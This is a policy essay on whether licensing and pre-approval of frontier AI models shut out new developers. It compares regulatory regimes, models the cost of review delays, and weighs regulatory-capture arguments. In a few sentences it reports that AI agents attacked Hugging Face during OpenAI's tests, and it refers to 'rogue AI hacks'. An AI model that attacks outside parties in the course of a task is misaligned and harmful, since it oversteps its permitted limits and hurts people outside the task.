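Drugs and frontier models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a drug usually bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, so the FDA can weigh the two for the same person. With a frontier model, the developer and its customers get most of the benefit, while the victims of an attack carried out with the model may never have used it. A regulator would have to decide how much danger to people who don't use the model is acceptable in return for a useful product.

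Finally, a model can do harm before anyone applies to sell it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, whereas an experimental drug in a locked laboratory endangers few people outside it. This is the best argument for *Certified Safe*'s controls on training. Regulators would still have to deal with companies that use a model internally without permission, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main problems of enforcement.

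*Certified Safe* names three urgent tasks that should begin well before an approval law takes effect. Researchers need better tests, policymakers need to start defining when a model is ready for release, and governments need better ways to detect large training runs. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the 2026 bill that would require approval before release, would also depend on the first two. Without them, its examiners would have no settled standard to apply, like the FDA when it reviews the first device of its kind, and they might face the same problem with every new model.

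## Which rules keep new developers out

Without a settled standard, a new developer can't tell what it must do to pass. A rule can also keep out a company like Calder if it costs too much, takes too long or leaves the decision to an official the company has no way to satisfy. The table compares nine regimes on these points and on whether incumbents help write the test that entrants must pass.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Cost before any sales | Wait before release | Officials' freedom to decide | Do incumbents help write the test? |
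|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Very low for a small company | None | Little: they have no application to refuse | Each large developer writes its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, with audits only for bigger ones | Low for a small company | None, but a stop order can last 45 days, then 90 at a time | Considerable, with a hearing and later court review | Partly: frameworks must draw on accepted industry practice |
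| S. 2938 | Developers of any size above 10^26 operations, and some that modify such models | Open-ended, because officials can keep requesting material | Unclear | Wide over requests, but no pass mark | Not formally: officials run the tests |
| Blumenthal–Hawley plan, 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Four compliance programmes | No deadline | Very wide: no listed grounds for refusal | Unstated |
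| White House reviews, 2026 | Closed models with advanced, risky abilities | Staff and testing time | 13 days for GPT-5.6; Fable 5 spent 19 days off sale | Very wide: unpublished criteria and no appeal | Unclear, but only participants can read the rules |
| China's filing system | Generative AI services for the public, whatever their size | Modest | Two to five months for a first model | Wide: a published test plus unpublished checks | Yes, along with some start-ups |
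| India's advisory, March 2024 | Unreliable or unfinished models | Unknown | No deadline | Almost unlimited | No |
| FDA approval of high-risk devices | Every device in the class | $75 million on average | 18 months on average in Stern's study | Limited by a legal standard, but vague for new products | Some outside advisers have industry ties |
| *Certified Safe* | Models above 10^26 operations and some unusual smaller ones | Probably high | Permission before training, then a final test | Wide during training, narrower once both sides agree the requirements | Applicants lead on the plan of experiments |

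A rule that costs little to comply with can still be a severe barrier, as in India. A heart valve maker pays far more, but it knows that the FDA must apply a legal standard. A long wait combined with wide official discretion is probably worst for a new developer, because investors can't estimate how much money the company needs to survive until the decision.

### Compliance costs and training costs

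Few published estimates exist of what frontier AI rules cost, and it is hard to tell who funded most of them. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, produced and published itself, warns that the burden could run into billions of dollars across the economy, but also calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and estimate the hours companies would spend on two other sets of rules, one of them covering privacy in California.

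The only figure specific to a frontier disclosure law seems to come from a similar exercise. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document on the website of Anthropic's Claude, estimates that compliance would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year. It appears to describe the act before lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53. The estimate is weak evidence, but it suggests an order of magnitude. At an assumed $250 an hour, the first year would cost $525,000 to $700,000.

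*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers, compared the estimated total investment behind a cutting-edge model, including chips, other hardware and engineers, with the cost of the evaluations and documents that the European Parliament wanted to require. It concluded that this cost would not hinder innovation in such models. The memo examined a draft article of the Act, so its conclusion may not hold for the final law.

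Training costs have risen since then. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI data to put the cost of the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's. These figures cover only the training run, and Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent on computing for research and development.

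If a training run at the threshold costs $80 million, $700,000 of paperwork adds less than 1%. A company that can't afford the paperwork probably can't afford to train the model either. Approval could cost far more. Makers of high-risk medical devices reported spending an average of $75 million, which would nearly double the cost of such a run.

Paperwork can still be harder for small organisations, which have fewer people to do it. Guha and colleagues cite the American government, which told its agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. Smaller agencies struggled to comply more than large ones did. American securities law addresses this by requiring less disclosure from smaller companies, much as SB 53 does.

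AI may also make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that future systems will plausibly do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, including running evaluations, compiling transparency reports, watching for incidents and notifying regulators. These are most of the duties in the disclosure laws, so Calder might one day handle them with a subscription instead of the department an incumbent once needed. Automating a company's compliance work would not shorten its wait for approval, though. The queue might even grow if every applicant could produce a thousand-page file overnight and the examiners had no similar tools.

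### What a three-month wait costs

In an example with invented figures, a company spends $600 million building a model and earns $75 million a month from it for ten months, until rivals' newer models take its customers. Revenue comes to $750 million and profit to $150 million. A disclosure rule that costs $3 million, several times the estimate for New York, would reduce the profit to $147 million, which would hardly change anyone's decision to build the model.

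Now suppose the company must wait three months for permission to sell. Its rivals' newer models still arrive on schedule, so it has only seven months of sales. Its revenue falls by $225 million, and it makes a loss of $75 million.

An incumbent with an equally good new model loses the same sales during the wait, but its older model, which the new one would have replaced, still earns $45 million a month. The delay therefore costs the incumbent only $90 million, leaving a profit of $60 million.

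Finally, suppose the regulator refuses one application in ten at the end of the wait. A refused model earns nothing, and the incumbent's older model also earns nothing after the decision.

| Rule | Entrant's average profit | Incumbent's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $150 million | $150 million |
| $3 million disclosure cost | $147 million | $147 million |
| Three-month wait | −$75 million | $60 million |
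| Three-month wait and 10% chance of refusal | −$127.5 million | $7.5 million |

Together, the wait and the risk of refusal remove the entrant's reason to build the model, but not the incumbent's. The averages also understate the entrant's problem. If the regulator refuses the entrant's only model, the company loses the whole $600 million and probably closes. An incumbent that submits ten models over several years can expect about one refusal and set money aside for it.

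The entrant breaks even if it waits two months for a decision. If it also faces a 10% chance of refusal, it breaks even at about five weeks. That chance of refusal would halve its expected profit, from $150 million to $75 million, even if the decision were instant. An entrant would therefore benefit if the regulator published a clear test early enough for it to avoid refusal, even if the test were demanding.

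Stop orders look much less harmful in this example, because most models never receive one. An order that takes a model off sale for 45 days costs about $111 million. If officials issued one against one in fifty models, the average cost would be about $2.2 million per model, less than the cost of disclosure. An entrant could survive a 45-day order, but not one that the Secretary of Commerce extended to four and a half months, which would cost about $330 million.

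These results depend heavily on the assumption that rivals don't wait. If a new law held up every company's next model for the same three months, the entrant could still have its ten months of sales, only later. Its main loss would be the cost of financing $600 million for another three months, or about $18 million at an interest rate of 12% a year. China's system is closer to the harsher case, in which only the entrant waits, because normally only a company's first model is held up.

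In the example, the entrant also has no other income. Chinese start-ups could serve business customers or launch abroad while they waited. A company earning $20 million a month from such work would lose $165 million from the delay instead of $225 million, and would still fall slightly short of breaking even.

### When only the most capable models wait

New developers can gain from a rule that delays only the leaders. Suppose officials review only models more capable than any already on sale, and each review takes three months. During that time, the leading laboratory can't sell its new model, so its followers can sell weaker ones to customers who would otherwise have bought it. By the time officials approve the leader's model, the followers may have caught up.

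Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month review that applied only to the leader could therefore erase its lead over Kimi and halve its lead over Ergo.

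Closed models have a longer lead in hacking, the ability that prompted the White House reviews. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Fable 5 was off the market for nineteen days, about a tenth of that lead. Anthropic lost sales, but a trailing developer would have needed a much longer delay to catch up.

Whether the leader loses its advantage depends on how the law defines "most capable". If officials review only the best model at the time, only the leader has to wait. If they review every model above a fixed level of ability, the followers reach that level a few months later and have to wait too. The leader then keeps most of its head start, and it already knows what officials want. An entrant is better off under the first definition until it is about to take the lead.

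A review that delays the leading developer may also slow any followers that train their models on the answers of the leader's models. The leader's head start would then shrink by less than the length of the review.

This counter-case weakens the general claim that pre-approval protects incumbents, at least for new developers willing to stay behind the leaders. It applies less to a start-up that hopes to overtake the leaders with one exceptional model, because that start-up would face the full review with no older product to sell, as in the example above.

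### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing compared

Guha and colleagues find some risk to competition in all four main American approaches. They expect licensing to do more damage than disclosure or registration, because it can raise costs, invite industry capture and concentrate economic power in a few large companies. They argue that a licence becomes a partial ban if its conditions are too onerous.

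Much of the evidence cited to show that licensing favours established companies comes from other industries. One study of 63 new drugs and biological products put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. Much of that money would go on research even without a regulator, so the figure exaggerates the barrier that approval alone creates. The more general argument, that established companies can bear the cost of a licence more easily, doesn't depend on this figure, and the worked example supports it.

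Disclosure rules may also favour companies with more resources, and they could weaken competition by helping companies coordinate. One study found that competition softened, especially in poorer areas, after a government required petrol stations to disclose their prices, because sellers could coordinate more easily. Something similar might happen if a few laboratories published exactly when they planned to release models or what would make them delay. SB 53 requires a report when a model goes on sale, which does little to help rivals coordinate, although published frameworks could reveal more.

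**Registration**, which is meant to inform the government, needn't be much of an obstacle if it only means filling in a form. Guha and colleagues worry that lawmakers tend to attach heavier duties to it, which would concentrate development among large organisations. They also warn that burdens on researchers and open-source communities could slow public understanding of AI.

Auditing can be effective, but it is expensive and needs independent auditors and criteria they can apply consistently. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies as large as Pell would have to pay for audits, and companies that size would have the revenue to do so.

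Which of the four approaches obstructs new developers most depends on the details. A licence with a published test and a thirty-day deadline might obstruct Calder less than a mandatory pre-release audit if only two auditors were available. Stanford HAI says a licensing agency would take months or years to set up. If a law required a licence from its first day, a new company could have nobody to apply to, while existing models might stay on sale.

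Jiawei Zhang argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) that licensing chatbots is unnecessary and even toxic to competition, and prefers transparency, traceability and audits. Zhang's reason is that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can correct much of the misinformation and bias in chatbots' answers. This is plausible when a chatbot gets a date wrong, because the user can check it elsewhere. Competition is little help against a model that gives someone working instructions for a pathogen, since a more accurate competitor would increase the danger.

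### Who writes the test

Companies that already sell frontier models know more about testing them than anyone else, so they will probably influence any standard. Their influence becomes a barrier only when other companies have to use their methods. In California, Anthropic can put expensive promises in its framework without obliging Calder to adopt any of them. The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to Representative Trahan's office, it would require large developers' frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches, including industry's. If the leaders all tested models in a certain kind of laboratory, Pell might have to pay for one too, even if it had a cheaper method that worked as well.

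Incumbents can also gain by starting early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has already begun working with the kind of embedded evaluators he wants federal law to require. If Congress passed such a law, Anthropic would have procedures in place when it took effect. A new developer would need to find evaluators, give them secure access and train staff to work with them, perhaps before it had sold anything.

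Excluding industry altogether would be difficult because there are few experts. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, came from a group that included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic. The group's advisers included Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI. Another member now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These ties are not evidence that the guide favours Anthropic or OpenAI. A regulator that refused to consult anyone with ties to a large laboratory would lose much of the available knowledge, but if it consulted only those people, it might never learn what a test would cost a company with sixty employees.

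One solution is to include younger companies in drafting the rules, as China's drafting committee did alongside Baidu and Alibaba. An American agency could reserve places for companies that have not yet released a frontier model, or publish the estimated cost of each test for a company with a single product. Guha and colleagues also suggest trying out rules before a licensing law takes effect, in regulatory sandboxes where companies test new products under supervision. An entrant with a place in the sandbox could learn what officials wanted while it was still building its model, but a scheme with room for only the five largest laboratories would put new developers at a disadvantage.

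### Thresholds that spare small firms and miss capable models

Exempting developers below a threshold can protect new developers much more than slightly reducing their paperwork. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds, but New York also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. The computing threshold counts operations from later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing the work into stages.

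But the computing threshold no longer reliably separates the most capable models from the rest. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many had used considerably fewer, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes training after a model's first stage. Another user replied that the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have crossed the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most".

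Anthropic would probably remain a frontier developer under SB 53, because one large model is enough to qualify. But the law requires a release report only for models above its computing-power threshold, so some of the best models of 2026 may not have needed one. If Calder matched one of those models without ever crossing the threshold, laws based on computing power would not hinder its entry, but they would also give officials no information about a model as capable as Anthropic's.

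The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, has warned that a threshold based on computing power could catch harmless systems and miss smaller ones that pose real risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would catch more of the capable models, but it would also cover companies that spent perhaps a tenth as much on training and are least able to withstand a delay.

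Lawmakers could instead use a developer's sales or number of users to decide whether a rule applies. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would require licenses only for dominant platforms, including those that offer generative AI. A start-up could operate for years without needing a license under such a law. But a company can release an important model before it has a large share of the market. OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

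A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit the purpose better, but a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law covered it. Even the smallest developers would have to pay to prove they were exempt. Officials could reduce this burden by using a cheap screening test and reserving the full evaluation for models that scored high on it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set limits on themselves based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but notes that loss does not depend on the later stage, in which models learn skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. One model could therefore be much more dangerous than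 another with the same loss. If lawmakers adopted loss as a legal threshold, an experienced laboratory could probably forecast fairly well whether its next model would cross it. Calder, with no earlier models to learn from, might find out only after paying to train the model.

### Open weights and continuing control

Open release is hard to combine with a licence that requires the holder to keep control of a model afterwards, because nobody can recall published weights. The vetoed SB 1047 included one such duty, the ability to shut a model down fully, which SB 53 left out, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. But the duty could return. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, still thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

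Suppose a licence requires a developer to be able to switch its model off, repair faults in every copy and cut off dangerous users. A company that sells access through its own servers can meet these requirements. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot meet them for copies on other people's computers, however safe the model is. The licence would therefore prevent open release even without an explicit ban.

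Such a licence would also affect companies that don't publish weights. Start-ups build products on open-weight models because they can run and adapt them without paying a developer for every answer. If the models disappeared, those start-ups would have to buy access from the few companies with licences, which would face less pressure to keep prices low. Entrants would also lose a quick way to win users from better-known companies.

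An American licence would also be hard to enforce abroad. Guha and colleagues expect the government would struggle to stop foreign developers from releasing frontier models, even with help from allies. A control requirement could prevent Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo while people in the United States could still download a successor to Kimi. American companies might be barred from selling services based on the Kimi model, but that would do little to stop criminals from using it.

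A legislature could require developers to control only the copies they still run. That would make open release legal again, but the duty would not cover downloaded copies, which are the most open to misuse because the people who download them can remove the safeguards. *Certified Safe*'s power of recall would be similarly weak against these copies.

A better option might be to test models more strictly before their weights are published, and impose no duty to control the weights afterwards. Examiners would first remove the model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and then measure what it could do. This would take into account that publication can't be undone, while letting an open-weight developer pass. The developer would still face the wait and the risk of refusal, usually with less revenue from the model to cover them.

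The examiners could also ask how much danger the new model adds. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia gave pointers about dangerous pathogens substantially similar to those chatbots gave in a widely reported study. They argue that regulators should compare a model with the information people can already get. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, refusing Calder's would do little for safety and would leave the earlier publisher without a competitor. A regulator could therefore clear such models quickly and reserve the full examination for the first open model at each new level of ability. It would have to compare each dangerous skill separately, because a model that is ordinary at hacking could still be unusually good at biology.

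Openness can also reveal faults that a licensing office misses. Guha and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where open access to software has helped people find and repair weaknesses. But faults are harder to repair in an open-weight model than in a hosted service, because the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version.

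## The argument that licensing pulls up the ladder

Some critics go further than saying that a licence costs a new developer more than an established one. They argue that licensing would protect the established developers even if its authors only wanted to prevent catastrophes. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. The leading AI companies asked governments to license their industry.
2. Under a licensing law, a new company can enter only if officials permit it.
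3. Established companies can meet the conditions for a licence more easily than new ones, and have more influence over what those conditions are.
4. Regulators drift towards the interests of the companies they license.
5. Licensing therefore protects established companies, whatever its purpose.

A licence could shut Calder out even if every executive who asked for one was sincere, so the conclusion doesn't depend on anybody's motives. The requests matter mainly as evidence, because a company presumably understands its own interests and seldom asks for a rule it expects to be harmed by.

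Critics find the exclusion easier to see under a licence than under a disclosure law. If an authority refuses Calder a licence, the company can't legally sell its model. It has a letter documenting the refusal, which it can appeal against. Under a disclosure law, Calder may quietly give up if the reports cost too much, but no official has shut it out. It could also break the law, pay a fine and keep selling.

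### Critics who doubt the danger and critics who accept it

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, argued in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that large companies had an interest in spreading fear of AI because it would lead to rules that "pull up the ladder" and protect their market position. His examples were licensing and burdensome reporting requirements. He called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview reported by SiliconANGLE (2023).

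Ng also thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. To illustrate a method of estimating the risk, he makes three guesses about the next hundred years: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means. Multiplied together, they give a risk of one in ten million. The result depends entirely on the guesses, and if each were ten times higher, the risk would be one in 10,000. The calculation also covers only extinction, while most licensing proposals are meant to prevent much smaller disasters too.

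Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in a 2023 post that the forum page *Regulate Us!* reproduces. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture the regulation of AI. He told three well-known researchers who had warned about AI that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition, and that very few of their colleagues believed their doomsday scenarios. He feared a different catastrophe, in which a small number of companies would control AI. Meta also had an interest in the matter, since it was publishing open-weight models that a strict licence might have banned.

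Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, makes a case against licensing that doesn't depend on doubting AI's danger. Howard (2023), *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, began with a critical review of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and considers two possible futures. If AI stops improving before it can threaten society, licensing would be unnecessary and might cause some regulatory capture, which Howard thinks people could tolerate. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would give a few companies the full models and leave everyone else with restricted services. Howard therefore thinks the case for licensing gets weaker as AI becomes more powerful, while its supporters think it gets stronger. He had made a related point in Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*,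 which holds that the people who control a technology are usually a greater risk than the technology itself.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton also treat licensing as the wrong remedy in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They worry that when thousands of products depend on the same few models, one security flaw could affect all of them, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. They describe the lobbying for licences as itself a form of regulatory capture, and expect that licensed companies would find it easier to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

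David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, wrote in August 2026 that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). That sounds like Howard's argument. But Sacks also defended the government's concern about Fable 5 in June, so he evidently thinks some models can be dangerous.

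### Did the leading companies ask for licensing?

OpenAI called for licensing. On 16 May 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether AI tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He agreed that a licensing agency should be able to revoke a licence, even if that put a company out of business. Asked later what rules he would make, he proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* carried the full answer). Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar call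 soon afterwards.

Other companies did not join in. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. When Graham pressed her on licences, she said only that some tools might need one. Jiawei Zhang recounts that eight days after the hearing, Altman himself warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of overregulation there.

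Two years later Altman took nearly the opposite position. On 8 May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Smith agreed that pre-approval would slow innovation. Altman's other answers in Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*, make it difficult to read him as still favouring a lighter licence, although Cruz's loaded question was only about a heavy-handed process. Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down", and a licence that officials can refuse is bound to slow some companies down. When a senator raised federal AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it."

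Politics may explain part of the change. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that senators discussed how to rein AI in under President Biden and how to build it under President Trump. The competition had changed too. Altman told Cruz that American models were ahead of Chinese ones by "not a huge amount of time". An American licence might hold back a start-up in California, but it would also delay OpenAI and do little to delay its Chinese rivals. A selfish company could therefore have wanted licensing in 2023 and rejected it in 2025, but so could a sincere one that had changed its mind, and the two testimonies don't show which OpenAI was.

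By July 2026 the leaders of three frontier laboratories wanted some kind of gate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals, all published within five weeks:

| Who | Model for the new body | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | The Federal Aviation Administration | Block a model's release from its first day |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision | Begin with voluntary reviews, which could become a condition of selling |
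| Altman (OpenAI) | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply |

Axios points out that start-ups would find certification much harder than these companies would. But the proposals came just after officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay one. A company in that position might want a formal approval process with known rules, even if smaller rivals posed no threat.

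Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what companies want. In July 2026 OpenAI, Google and other technology companies signed a letter defending open-weight models on the grounds that they create rivalry among developers and across chips, applications and services (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Yet OpenAI had reportedly been lobbying alongside Anthropic against Chinese open models, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Foundation Capital is a venture capital firm, so it has its own interest in cheap open models.

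Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. In its statement, it opposed a ban on open weights but called for compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, which Foundation Capital considers close to a ban. It also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the letter defended distillation as an ordinary technique. Distillation is one of the quickest ways to catch up with a leader, so restricting it could protect Anthropic's lead more directly than some licences would. Anthropic can fairly reply that a rival who copies its model's abilities this way is profiting from its investment.

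Evidence of private motives is weaker still. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn reports both statements, but nobody has produced a recording or a named witness.

### Permission, influence and drift

Only a very broad law would require everybody to get permission. Altman's 2023 proposal would have let companies below a threshold enter without it. Howard answers that a new developer would still need permission once its model became as good as the best on sale, so a threshold would exempt companies that follow the leaders but not one that threatens to overtake them.

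Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments could not enforce a licence against people determined to ignore it. They note that training an image-recognition model of a given quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and expect that too many people would eventually be able to afford a dangerous model for anyone to police. This seems to conflict with their claim that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Both could be true if honest companies obeyed the law and criminals did not, so that Calder waited for its licence while a criminal group trained a model in secret. But the two objections do weaken each other somewhat, because the more companies a licence keeps out, the fewer dangerous models there will be.

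A slow or unpredictable licence does give incumbents an advantage, as the earlier example of a three-month wait showed. The advantage is much smaller when the licence is quick and its test is published.

The 2023 hearing also showed how companies come to influence the conditions. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly, then asked which rules they would write. Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that the rules would cover. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who said that Congress would laugh at a JPMorgan chief executive who argued that banks should write their own rules because finance is too complicated for lawmakers.

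Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says large technology companies used the Senate's later AI forums to seek licensing that would largely cut out competitors. His firm invests in start-ups, so the accusation serves its interests too. Opponents of licensing could also use the forums, and Ng wrote his statement against licensing for one of them.

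*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) maps how industry interferes in AI regulation and how governments go along with it, and looks to other industries for ways to resist. Research like this can show how companies reach officials, but it can't by itself show that licensing is a product of capture, because a company can use the same access to obtain a licensing law, a weaker law or no law at all. Influence becomes capture only if the resulting rule serves the industry at the public's expense, and the two sides disagree about whether licensing does.

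Evidence is mixed on whether regulators come to favour the companies they license. In drug approval, Carpenter and colleagues found that companies that entered the market early gained an advantage, but that pressure from patients explained it better than regulatory capture did. In June 2026 American officials acted against two market leaders within weeks, which is some evidence that favouritism isn't automatic. Officials who have dealt with the same few companies for ten years might behave differently.

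The premises therefore support only the narrower conclusion that a slow, vague licence will protect incumbents even if it is well intended. A licence with a short deadline and a clear test might protect them very little, and nothing in the argument justifies treating the two alike.

### Opposing a licence can serve incumbents too

Altman's 2025 testimony doesn't clear OpenAI of seeking favourable rules, because a large company can also gain from a weak national law that overrides stricter state ones.

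Suppose a state requires developers with revenue above $500 million to pay for an audit that costs $20 million a year, and exempts Calder. Congress then replaces the audit with a national reporting duty that costs every frontier developer $2 million a year. A large laboratory saves $18 million a year, while Calder, which used to pay nothing, now pays $2 million. The new law is weaker and requires no licence, yet it moves part of the burden from the incumbent to the entrant. The FRONTIER Act would do this on a small scale, since it would expose Calder to daily fines that SB 53 doesn't impose on companies of its size.

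National rules can also help entrants, because a sixty-person company struggles to follow several states' laws. If Congress exempted small developers, Calder would gain from national rules along with the large laboratory, and the public would lose the audits. That outcome might still be regulatory capture, but it would not keep new developers out. Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill similarly worried that weak federal rules would replace stronger state ones.

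The large companies don't agree about pre-emption either. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. If critics count both support for a rule and opposition to it as signs of capture, no company could disprove the charge. It is more useful to ask who would pay under a particular rule and who would be exempt.

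### What supporters of licensing reply

A rule isn't wrong just because a company gains from it. Kahn compares AI to restaurants, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but diners are better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Critics can answer that frontier AI has only a few serious competitors. Diners would hardly notice the loss of one restaurant in 3,000, but if a licence requirement keeps out the only laboratory likely to challenge the leading AI companies, prices could stay high for years.

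Amodei's reply, in August 2026, was that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", often by exempting companies with low revenue or training costs. Such exemptions meet much of the objection, but they leave a gap in the protection that justified the licence, because a dangerous model is no safer when its developer is small. Thresholds can also catch more companies over time. If a training run at the legal threshold costs $80 million today and computing prices halve every two years, the same run would cost $10 million in six years, and companies with far less money would need a licence. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to keep raising the threshold, and incumbents might lobby them not to.

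Supporters also argue that careful design can limit capture. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed conflict-of-interest rules, and a law could add deadlines, published tests and appeals. Howard thinks such protections would have to withstand an unusually strong temptation to capture the licensing board, because deciding who may build the most powerful technology on the planet could make it the most powerful group in the world. The reward for controlling it would therefore grow as AI improved. The two sides do agree that governments should be better equipped to assess AI themselves. Howard wants governments to build their own expertise so that they don't have to defer to industry, and Ng wants more money for federal agencies to estimate the risks, both of which a licensing authority would need.

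The most serious reply is that the public bears the risk if nobody checks a model before release. SB 53, for example, lets a developer sell a model even after accurately reporting a danger.

Critics of licensing propose other safeguards. Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a weapon, and would regulate products instead of models. He would demand more transparency from services with very large audiences, because they can do more harm and have the resources to comply. Howard would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would also secure that infrastructure, including laboratories that print DNA. Both expect open models to help defenders find and repair weaknesses.

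These alternatives would reduce some risks without making Calder wait for approval. But the events of 2026 count against one of Howard's main reasons for preferring them. He argued that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, where no rule about finished products or sensitive customers would have applied.

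Ng's proposed warning sign for biological weapons also looks unreliable. He suggests that drug companies would start producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before a terrorist group could use AI to make a weapon. But the weapon could come first, because it wouldn't have to go through the years of trials that a cure does.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that licensing would gain a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. A few years would still be much longer than the gap in late 2026, when open-weight models were only months behind the leaders, and defenders could use the time to repair a great deal of vulnerable software or prepare vaccines. Whether the extra time justifies licensing depends on what happens to competition meanwhile.

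Each side's remedy could increase the danger that the other side fears. Howard and Sacks fear that a few companies or officials will hold power over everybody else, and a licence could strengthen those few. Leaving access open makes it more likely that one of the many people with access will cause a disaster, which is what supporters of licensing fear. Rejecting a licence wouldn't remove the danger that Howard fears, though. Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models take so much computing to train and run, and that open weights only partly solve this. Howard lists advantages that Google had without any licence, including its data, its own chips and its data centres. Licensing would add to the existing concentration, but nobody has measured by how much.

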